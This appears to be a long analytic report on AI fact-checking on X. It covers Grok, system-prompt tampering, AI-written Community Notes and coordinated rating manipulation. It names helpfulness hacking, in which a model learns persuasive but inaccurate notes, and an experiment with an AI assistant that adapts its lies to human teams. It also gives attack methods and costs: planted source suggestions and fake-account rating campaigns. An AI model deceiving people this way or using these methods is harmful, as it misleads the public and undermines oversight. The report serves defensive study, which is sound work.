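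In June 2025, during the Israel-Iran war, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. NewsGuard found that the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity wrongly confirmed it. A user who sensibly asked both bots for a second opinion would have felt more certain of a false claim. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots also repeated it as fact. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled pictures of older wars that were circulating at the time.

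People can influence Grok in this way without meaning to. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname. xAI said that Grok had none, so it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the earlier incident and gave undesirable answers based on it (quoted in Willison, 2025). A coordinated group could probably do the same deliberately, at least on a subject with few other sources. None of the three large studies of Grok measured how often posts on X change its verdicts.

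### The operator as a possible attacker

People who post on X have to influence Grok one subject at a time, but xAI can change all of its answers at once. The easiest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. Whoever controls the system prompt can affect the verdict, the explanation and the choice of sources without planting any evidence.

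In May 2025, Grok answered questions about unrelated matters, such as business software, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and journalists have widely disputed. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the person had got around its review process, but did not name them or publish the instruction.

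xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures were a reasonable response to a rogue insider, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

The published prompts soon proved unreliable. After the "MechaHitler" replies in July, xAI blamed instructions that included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts for that line and could not find it. Staff were updating the public copy by hand, and it didn't match what Grok had been using.

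xAI hadn't described the July instructions as the work of an intruder, and they seem to have had effects that nobody there wanted. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". An operator could therefore distort fact-checks by accident, with an instruction that was only meant to change Grok's tone.

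The operator's views can also affect the answers without any such instruction. In the statement Willison quotes, xAI acknowledged that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what xAI or its founder, Elon Musk, had said, to align itself with the company. xAI said it had changed the prompt to prevent this. The problem arose with questions of opinion, but many posts that people want checked mix opinion with fact, and some are about Musk.

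Users noticed the May change within a day because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about other things. A more careful insider could limit the instruction to posts about one company or one election. Each answer would then be on topic and might sound normal. Readers would have to compare many answers to see a pattern, and the typical answer has only 44 views.

Outsiders could look for such changes by asking Grok the same questions every day. Full Fact does this with other chatbots and compares their answers with its own benchmark answers. A sudden shift on one subject would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove tampering, since new evidence or an ordinary update to the model can also change a verdict. The method would also miss changes on subjects nobody thought to ask about.

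## AI-written Community Notes judged by volunteers

Unlike Grok's replies on X, AI-written Community Notes need approval from volunteers before the public sees them. Since September 2025, people outside X have been able to run AI accounts that write notes. Only human volunteers can rate the notes, and the bridging algorithm uses their ratings to select which ones to show publicly.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can do much of the research and writing as long as people keep the final say, because trust in a note depends on who judged it rather than who drafted it. They expect human writers to remain better at breaking news, niche subjects and understanding how readers will take a post. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

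*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown to the public in June 2026. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day, written by people and AI combined, was 86% higher than just before the first AI account joined. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which released the Community Writer, so they are assessing their own product.

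### How an AI account earns the right to write

Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can apply to run an AI writer, unless their X account is already a Community Notes contributor. The AI writer first writes practice notes, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A small model also predicts whether raters would think the notes address the post's claims and avoid opinion. None of these checks establishes whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it.

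After that, the account's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the number of its recent notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active.

AI accounts choose from lists of posts that users have requested a note on or asked Grok to check. They can write only notes that call a post misleading, so they can't confirm that a post is true.

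### The bridging algorithm

The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater term is higher for people who rate everyone generously. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm infers viewpoints only from who has agreed with whom in the past. On X, these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right.

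A note's helpfulness score is the note term, which is what remains after the formula accounts for generosity and shared viewpoints. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* puts the publication threshold at 0.4.

Suppose two people write notes under the post claiming that Harbourton's bus fares have doubled. Note A reads, "The card fare rose 40%, not 100%. The mayor's enemies are lying again." Note B reads, "The card fare rose 40%, from $2.00 to $2.80. Only the paper ticket has doubled." The raters are 90 supporters of the mayor, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 opponents, with a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, the overall average and the rater term sum to 0.3 for every rater.

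| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from supporters | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from opponents | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from all 100 raters | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Note term (helpfulness score) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0 for supporters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents. Note A would win a simple vote, but its score is only 0.2 because its popularity comes from one side, whereas note B passes.

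Both notes give the correct card fare, but the formula does not measure accuracy. If note B had wrongly put the new fare at $2.40 and both sides had believed it, it would still have scored 0.5. Bridging is a good defence against falsehoods that only one side wants to believe, but it does much less against those that neither side can recognise, such as the wrong bus fare for a city most raters have never visited.

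### A field test with late notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. Grok searched for evidence, and a small OpenAI model decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the AI and human notes together received 108,169 ratings. Li and Bakker work at MIT, but both co-wrote the 2025 proposal with X's staff, three of whom they thank for discussions.

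The AI did worse than people on the simplest measure, the share of notes that X showed to the public (13.1% compared with 18.0%). But AI accounts could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write immediately. On posts that got both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

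Fewer ratings lower a note's score even if raters like it just as much. The algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome the pull. Suppose, for illustration, that a note deserves a score of 0.5 and that the pull is as strong as six extra ratings implying a score of zero. With *n* real ratings, the score is 0.5 × *n* / (*n* + 6). With 51 ratings, the note scores 0.45, which is enough for publication, but with 22 it scores 0.39, which is too low.

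Li and Bakker tried several ways to make the comparison fairer. Individual raters liked the AI notes more. On average, 90% of politically neutral raters' ratings on an AI note were "helpful", compared with 77% on a human note. The figures were 80% and 68% for raters on the left, and 73% and 67% for those on the right. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed about 28% of AI notes and 27% of human notes.

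The AI notes' advantage is therefore modest, and it doesn't appear on every measure. Most raters who saw both kinds of note on a post gave them the same rating. When Li and Bakker compared the original scores of AI and human notes on the same post, giving each post equal weight, the AI note scored higher only 46% of the time. At most, these results suggest that the AI's notes were about as likely as human ones to reach the public once enough people had rated them.

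### Why other studies find a bigger gap

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by Spence Purnell, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI accounts, 24 in all, wrote 31,464 of them. The study reports a large advantage for AI. Its preferred measure, the verdict success rate, is the share of notes rated helpful among those that raters judged either helpful or unhelpful. This measure can also be calculated from Li and Bakker's results.

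| | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | AI verdict success | Human verdict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | 92% | 81% |
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% | 89% | 69% |

Li and Bakker's AI writer scores worse on the share of notes shown but better on verdict success, even though both are calculated from the same notes. Verdict success leaves out every note that never got a verdict, which in R Street's data means about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human ones. Withdrawing weak notes also raises an account's verdict success without improving its writing. The Community Writer withdraws notes when early ratings suggest that they will fail, so fewer of them last long enough to be rated not helpful.

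AI and human writers cover different posts, which probably explains much of the gap in how often their notes are shown. R Street pooled all notes instead of comparing those on the same post. AI accounts work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people write about whatever they like, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI chose, 18.0% of human notes were shown to the public. That is twice the human rate in R Street's data and the same as R Street's rate for AI.

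A smaller part of the gap may come from human notes that describe a post as not misleading, which X doesn't display. These made up about 18% of the human notes in R Street's data, and leaving them out would raise the share of human notes shown from 8.9% to 11% at most. Subject matter doesn't explain the whole gap either, since AI notes did better within every subject R Street examined. On politics, X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. But it may still be easier to write a successful note on a flagged political post than on the average political post.

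R Street is a think-tank with a position on these policy questions. Its study recommends that the United States avoid European-style content moderation rules, that federal law override state AI laws in this area, and that Congress leave platforms' legal immunity for users' posts as it is. To support the second recommendation, the study describes the most productive AI writers as the work of small operators, often individuals, but it also lists as a limitation that nobody outside X can tell who runs these accounts. This is a reason to doubt the policy argument more than the percentages, which are based on public data that anyone can check.

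For CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), journalists at Columbia University's Tow Center looked at eight AI accounts in the first two months. They concluded that, among notes with a rating, volunteers judged AI-written notes helpful about as often as human-written ones, though quality varied a lot between AI accounts. The article gives no figures for the comparison, and there were far fewer AI notes then. R Street counted 93 in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026.

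Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible to the public in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that this growth showed that people valued AI notes. The growth shows that many AI notes passed the vote, but an account can also reach a large share by writing a huge number of notes with an ordinary success rate. Miller and colleagues cite the same analysis as also finding that AI writers had higher success rates. That comparison, like R Street's, doesn't control for which posts the writers chose.

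Indicator describes the people behind the AI accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Some of the eight accounts may have been X's own, since the Community Writer uses several accounts and produced more than half of visible notes a month later. One operator's blind spots could then affect a large share of the notes the public sees. Miller and colleagues call AI and human writers complementary, partly because 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes. They infer that human writers saw those notes and felt no need to add their own. That may be true of some, but others may never have seen the post or may have given up writing notes.

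### A false draft that spread without approval

Raters vote on which notes X displays, but they can't stop people from copying a draft. In October 2025, the news channel MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at the "No Kings" protests in Boston. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle claimed in a proposed note that the footage was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC both established that this was wrong, and raters never approved the note.

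According to CJR, screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which was later deleted. People accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually acknowledged its error. Human review had kept the note off the public page, but anyone who saw only the screenshot could easily have mistaken it for a published note.

CJR found other mistakes that raters caught, including a note that called President Trump a private citizen during his second term. Many raters would spot that error immediately, but to reject the Boston note, they had to find out when a video of a crowd was filmed.

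### Notes that people help Grok revise

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate it and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts. De and another team member, Martin Saveski, had co-written the 2025 proposal with X's staff.

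Grok adopted about 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only about 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. Almost half of all suggestions contained no link or other verifiable information. About 5% objected to any use of AI in Community Notes.

The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first. De and colleagues credit human feedback, which is plausible, but Grok is more likely to replace badly rated notes than well-rated ones. A note whose first score was low by chance would tend to score higher the next time even if the revision changed nothing important. De and colleagues also report that the best version beat the first, which was bound to happen because the first version is one of the candidates for best.

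Few of these notes reach the public. Only 1.8% achieved helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. If the 1.8% counts each version of a note separately, the share of posts that got a helpful note could be higher, but no more than about 3%. One likely reason for the low rate is a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, the minimum for a score, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

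The posts may also be harder to check or less widely seen, since 76.5% of them had attracted no other note. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that asking reviewers to do more will improve oversight. The participants were unusually committed, averaging 936 past ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes. They also held more polarised views, and suggestions from raters at the political extremes were associated with smaller improvements.

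### Training an AI on what raters like

Li, De and colleagues also proposed using the ratings to train AI note writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. The bridging formula combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and the writing model is rewarded for raising that score. In principle, the writing model learns to write notes that both sides will accept, without waiting for anyone to rate them.

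The Community Writer applies a similar idea, though Miller and colleagues describe the training only briefly. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether raters will like a draft, and a further check compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Once volunteers start rating, a separate program can delete the note after as few as three ratings. This saves raters' time but gives the first few raters, including any who are coordinating, a lot of influence.

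Both of the system's writing models search the web for evidence, and for posts with pictures or video, one check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. Miller and colleagues measure success by the number of helpful notes, their views, their speed, and how many ratings it takes to get each helpful note. They report no expert assessment of whether the notes are accurate.

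Users who request a note can also influence what the AI reads by suggesting posts on X as sources. The specially trained Grok model receives the most popular suggestions. This is useful when a witness has posted the original video. In Harbourton, however, friends of the mayor's rival could request a note under an accurate post about the $2.80 fare and suggest a post with a photo of a $4.00 ticket. Grok might then write a calm, seemingly well-sourced note that wrongly corrects the post, and raters elsewhere would have little reason to notice that the photo showed a paper ticket. Miller and colleagues do not report testing the system against planted suggestions.

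### Helpful notes and accurate notes

The central risk, which Li, De and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking", is that a model trained to get high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but aren't accurate. They expect this risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

Human raters can easily find an accurate note unhelpful. R Street describes AI notes that checked a joke as if it were a factual claim, and "note not needed" was the most common reason raters gave for rejecting AI notes. Wack and colleagues found that when claims seemed harder to check, raters complained more often that notes missed key points, but no more often that they were incorrect.

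Notes that are wrong but rated helpful are the more dangerous case. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Crowd* that raters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy. Their test collection, HealthNotes, contains 634 health notes that volunteers had rated helpful and 634 rated not helpful. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assess whether the evidence each note cited was relevant and, if so, whether the note represented it faithfully.

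About 75% of the helpful notes passed both tests. Another 11% cited irrelevant evidence, and 14%, or 89 notes, misrepresented relevant evidence. Two human experts reviewed those 89 and found claims that the source didn't support, distorted or selective readings, and overstated conclusions. Only 44% of the notes rated not helpful passed both tests, so the ratings partly reflect whether a note uses its sources properly.

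"Correct" here means faithful to the cited page, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of helpful notes are false. One failed note answered a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. It linked to a general page about heart disease that didn't mention the vaccines. Raters may have known that the claim was absurd and approved a true note despite its useless source. Conversely, a note that faithfully repeats a planted page would count as correct.

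Research on accuracy is more reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) gives the figure as 98%. But that research was published in 2024, before X allowed AI writers, and covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. It can't show how well raters would catch errors by a model that had learned what they like.

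HealthNotes doesn't establish that fluency was the cause, because the researchers didn't measure how fluent the notes were or show raters the same content in better and worse prose. Raters may just not have opened the links. In either case, an attacker could get a polished note past raters even if its link doesn't support it.

In Li and Bakker's study, raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and unbiased language, and criticised them less often as argumentative. Among raters who found fault with a note, about the same share called it incorrect (24% for AI notes and 23% for human notes). AI notes may still have contained fewer errors, since they drew less criticism overall. But the results suggest that tone and apparent sourcing account for much of their advantage, and a model can learn to imitate both.

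AI writing is not necessarily less accurate than human writing. In the HealthNotes tests, OpenAI's o3 model found its own evidence for the posts with helpful notes, and 94% of its notes passed both checks, compared with 75% of the human notes. GPT-4.1 may have judged text from another AI too leniently, but three human annotators comparing 100 pairs of notes also preferred o3's in 87. However, the researchers did not train o3 on Community Notes ratings, and that training could lead to helpfulness hacking.

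### Checking the sources before the vote

Wu and colleagues, who designed the HealthNotes tests for their own note-writing system, propose checking a note's relevance and faithfulness before its helpfulness. X could add such a step and still let volunteers decide. This check would have stopped the note with the irrelevant heart disease page.

Li, De and colleagues suggest showing raters a debate in which one AI model argues against a note and another defends it. The debate might reveal that a note misuses a source, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment at Google DeepMind, showing people two opposing arguments did not make them more accurate. Volunteers already leave most notes without a verdict, and they may not want to read two more arguments about each one.

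R Street proposes adding AI raters, whose ratings would count less than human ones, to help clear the backlog. It would train them on past human ratings from across the political spectrum. They could sort notes much faster than people, but they would learn whatever habits led people to approve the notes with unsupported claims. If developers trained the AI writers on the same ratings, writers and raters would tend to share those blind spots, and a note that exploited one could win the AI raters' approval before any person had opened its link.

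## Coordinated manipulation of Community Notes ratings

An attacker who signs up as a Community Notes rater can help get a false note published or keep an accurate one hidden without having to deceive anyone about the facts.

### What the bridging algorithm can and can't block

If the mayor's rival in Harbourton got 200 like-minded friends to rate a false note about fares helpful, the bridging algorithm would discount most of their ratings because they came from one side. But the algorithm infers sides only from past ratings, so accounts that have often disagreed appear to be on opposite sides even if one person controls them all. If those accounts later rate the same note helpful, the algorithm could count this as support from both sides.

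Hiding a note takes less effort than getting one published because the attacker only has to disrupt agreement among raters. *Needs More Ratings* simulated both attacks on X's main scoring formula. A single rating from an established account was enough to hide 24.4% of published notes, but enough to publish only 0.2% of pending ones. The simulation used an approximate copy of the formula that lacked some of X's safeguards, so the real percentages may be lower.

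A hidden note may also never recover. Among the unpublished notes in the same study that had good ratings but too few of them, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

### How many hostile raters it takes

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (November 2025) ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings. Simulation let the researchers set which notes deserved publication and which raters were honest, neither of which is known for certain in real data. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and the researchers matched the mix of ratings, and their spread across notes and raters, to X's data.

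The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the baseline condition, it left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished. When raters varied widely in how generous they were, it missed more than 80%. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the problem.

The researchers then made some raters hostile. Uncoordinated raters marked down any note they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. Coordinated raters marked down only the helpful notes that leaned one way politically. Hiding all of those notes took about 20% of raters and did not affect notes leaning the other way.

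Fewer hostile raters were needed if the honest raters were polarised, or if they mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the other. Hostile raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes if they made up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how these conditions were combined. The study's summary gives the range as 5–20%, which later papers quote.

To filter out unreliable raters, X ignores anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This works while hostile raters are rare. But the outcomes depend on the same ratings, so once about 12% of raters are hostile, they push enough helpful notes below the threshold for being rated helpful to make their own ratings look correct. Honest raters who called those notes helpful then look unreliable.

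Some of the study's assumptions favour the attacker. For example, its hostile raters always recognise a helpful note, which real ones would not always do. But the percentages may make an attack sound harder than it is. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, and 5% of them would be nearly 58,000 people. The simulation scattered hostile raters across notes at random, whereas real attackers can all rate the same note. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so 5–20% is roughly five to 18 hostile ratings, and hiding one note might take only about that many accounts.

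### The cost of forging agreement

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite attack, in which coordinated accounts get a weak note published. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth interned there. The paper covers only the core scoring formula, without the safeguards that X adds to it.

They used X's ratings up to January 2025 to calculate how many well-chosen extra ratings would lift each recent note over the publication threshold of 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten. The first column of results is for fake accounts that cover only the range of viewpoints such accounts reached in a simulation, and the second is for fake accounts that cover the wider range found among real raters.

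| Note's original score | Simulated range of viewpoints | Full range of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

According to the study's summary, attackers could promote up to 10.7% of "lower quality" notes. The more cautious figure is 7.0%, based on viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached. "Lower quality" means only that a note had a low score, so some of these notes may be accurate. Attackers could not promote notes that raters had clearly rejected, so the risk mostly involves notes that were already close to the threshold.

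The researchers also estimated the cost of promoting one note:

cost = one-off analysis + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating)

One estimate puts the cost of the analysis at almost nothing, because X publishes its code and data. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating takes about five cents of labour. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost about $30.50, of which $30 is for phone numbers.

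The model leaves out the work of building up rating histories and the six months an account must exist before it can rate, but it also ignores that an attacker could use the same accounts on many notes. It is more useful for showing that accounts are the main expense than for estimating what a real attack would cost.

### What X's safeguards change

X has since added a filter that makes this more expensive. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and the filter recalculates each note's score from those requested ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues give the example of asking a random 1% of contributors about each note. An attacker would then need 100 times as many accounts, costing about $3,000 per note.

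X's older safeguards include looking for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both work best when an attacker keeps reusing the same accounts, so a single attack on one important note may be the hardest to detect. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but this does little against an attacker whose accounts already appear to come from both sides.

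These defences seem better at stopping bad notes than at rescuing good ones. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the new filter can block a note but can't restore one that hostile raters have hidden. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that it stops suspiciously correlated ratings from "contributing to notes achieving helpful status". Social Media Today interprets this as also covering coordinated attempts to reject notes, but the quoted statement covers only promotion.

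### Documented cases

The best-documented case comes from the 2024 British general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together to target notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. The accounts rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the corrective notes disappeared from view.

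Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and says their arguments were not always wrong. Other Conservative supporters may have marked down the same notes without coordination, so the five accounts may not have caused all the losses. But so few accounts could plausibly have had an effect. In simulations reported in *Needs More Ratings*, five established accounts were enough to hide two-thirds of published notes.

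Some accounts openly ask their followers to rate notes unhelpful. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025), the account Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting this gained helpful status within about three hours. The account then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. *Get Noted* identifies at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. It doesn't report how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes, so the appeal may not be why the note lost its status.

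Other accusations are weaker. *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024), an article in the partisan outlet The Federalist, accuses Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of manipulating X to suppress criticism. The Mooknayak's *The Dark Side of X's Fact-Checking* alleges that a coordinated faction got abusive notes published under posts by Indian politicians, but it presents no rating data, so readers can't tell coordination from ordinary agreement among raters.

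The two better-documented cases concern hiding notes. Neither shows accounts faking agreement between political opponents, which researchers have so far demonstrated only in simulations.

Attacks may also go unrecognised. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that ratings became substantially polarised after X displayed a note, but could not clearly separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation in the data. Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that it had found no gaming of its own Community Notes programme. In its March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board was not convinced that Meta's safeguards were adequate, pointing out that a published note stays open to further ratings for two weeks, which gives a coordinated group time to get it removed.

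### Remedies and their costs

Raising the publication threshold would force an attacker to forge more ratings, but it would also delay good notes and block more of them. It might also help people who want to hide notes, because fewer notes would clear the threshold by a wide margin. Stricter identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive but shut out some honest volunteers.

X could also be stricter with unreliable raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* suggests focusing on those who undervalue published notes, though this would probably catch some honest raters with high standards. *Auditing the Auditors* warns that when people are judged by how often they match the outcome, they may rate and write what they expect the majority to like, since those who repeatedly disagree can lose the right to write notes. If a hostile group has already changed the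 outcomes, this pressure would push honest raters towards the group's position.

A sudden drop in the number of published notes favouring one side could reveal an attack. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to about 1%. But detecting the drop requires knowing which side each note favours, and the algorithm's own estimates of this became less accurate during an attack, so the researchers call for an outside check. Even with such a check, the drop would be too small to notice if the attackers targeted a single note.

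The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested to the Oversight Board that certified fact-checkers' votes could count for more, or that their notes could be approved automatically. This would make it harder for fake accounts to outvote fact-checkers, but fact-checkers have little spare time, and readers who distrust them might trust the notes less.

The Board advised Meta to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. In its June 2026 reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta accepted the Board's country criteria only in part and said it would consider them as it planned its expansion.

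### Publishing notes by precedent

*Needs More Ratings*, published in November 2026, proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures: the note's support and opposition on each side, the number of raters on each side, and the number of those raters with strongly partisan viewpoints. To be published, a note would have to do at least as well on every measure as five earlier published notes, and no rejected note could do at least as well as the new one on every measure. The new note would also have to pass with one more strongly hostile rating added.

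The study applied this rule to 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Used alongside X's current system, the rule would have published 39.2% more notes. It would typically have published notes that both methods approved 0.9 hours earlier. Raters whom X had sampled at random rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X published.

The simulations of attacks by established accounts show the trade-off:

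| Attack | Accounts used | Main formula alone | With the precedent rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a published note | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| | 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Promoting a pending note | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| | 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% |

The rule gives a note two ways to qualify, which makes it much harder for one hostile account to hide it and easier for a small group to promote it. Neither method offers much protection against 20 accounts.

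A stricter version, in which a single supportive rating can't push a note past the threshold, would reduce the success rate of five accounts promoting a note from 17.7% to 11.9%. But it would also cut additional notes from 35,945 to 19,927 and the typical time saved to about ten minutes. X would have to decide whether hidden corrections or false ones do more harm. The cases documented so far suggest that hidden corrections are the more immediate problem, though attackers might change tactics if X adopted the rule.

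### If AI writers learn from manipulated ratings

X trains one of its AI note writers on what raters have found helpful, so manipulated ratings could affect notes that the attackers never see. None of the studies described here tests this, so what follows is inference.

If a group repeatedly manipulates ratings to hide accurate notes about one political party, a model trained on the results might learn to associate failure with those notes' subject, sources or wording. It could then write fewer such notes, or weaker ones, even after X had banned the accounts responsible. Faked agreement among raters would have the opposite effect, by giving the model misleading notes as examples of success.

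Manipulated ratings could do widespread damage because a few AI writers produce so many of the notes the public sees. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, says that six AI writers now dominate and that X runs all of them. If those six learn from the same ratings, they may all pick up the same distortion.

A small group's ratings might also have little effect among millions of honest ones. The risk is probably greatest on narrow subjects with few ratings, such as a local election, where a handful of accounts could supply much of the relevant training data. X could reduce the risk by training only on ratings it had requested from randomly chosen contributors, but it would then have far fewer examples, especially on those subjects.

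## How to test a human and an assistant together

Abdelnabi and Fritz warned in 2023 that planting and hiding evidence, as they had done, might mislead fact-checkers and ordinary users, but they left testing this to later researchers. They said such a study would be difficult because the tampering has to be realistic but ethical, and researchers have to choose suitable topics, measure success by what people perceive, and allow for differences in knowledge and experience.

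A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no study that gave real reviewers an assistant working from poisoned evidence and measured how well they judged the claims. One may exist, but recent papers on evidence attacks still mostly measure how software performs, as Qazi and colleagues did in November 2026. *FORGE* (2026), which describes an attack on AI research agents, used people only as annotators. They judged whether planted material had influenced each of 300 claims, and agreed with an automatic checker on 94.7% of them. This is good evidence that the checker works, but it doesn't show whether an unsuspecting reader would have believed the claims.

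Companies often hire people to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that companies should test human review the same way, as a security control that might not work. How well it works depends on workload, time pressure, access to independent evidence and how easily the reviewer can challenge the AI. A newsroom's promise that an editor checks every verdict doesn't describe any of these conditions.

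### The closest experiment so far

*Learning to Lie* used a trivia game to test a secretly hostile AI assistant that adapted to real people, though the game involved no documents. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds. In each round, the players answered a question separately, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right.

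For ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time and did not try to mislead. For the next 15, it decided in each round whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the player with the best record so far, if that player was wrong, so the lie matched the answer of a teammate the others had good reason to trust.

The researchers built two versions of the attacker. One predicted the players' trust with a formula from psychology, and the other with a small neural network fitted to data from the game. According to the study's summary, both harmed the teams, but the drop in scores was statistically significant only with the neural network (p = 0.12 for the formula).

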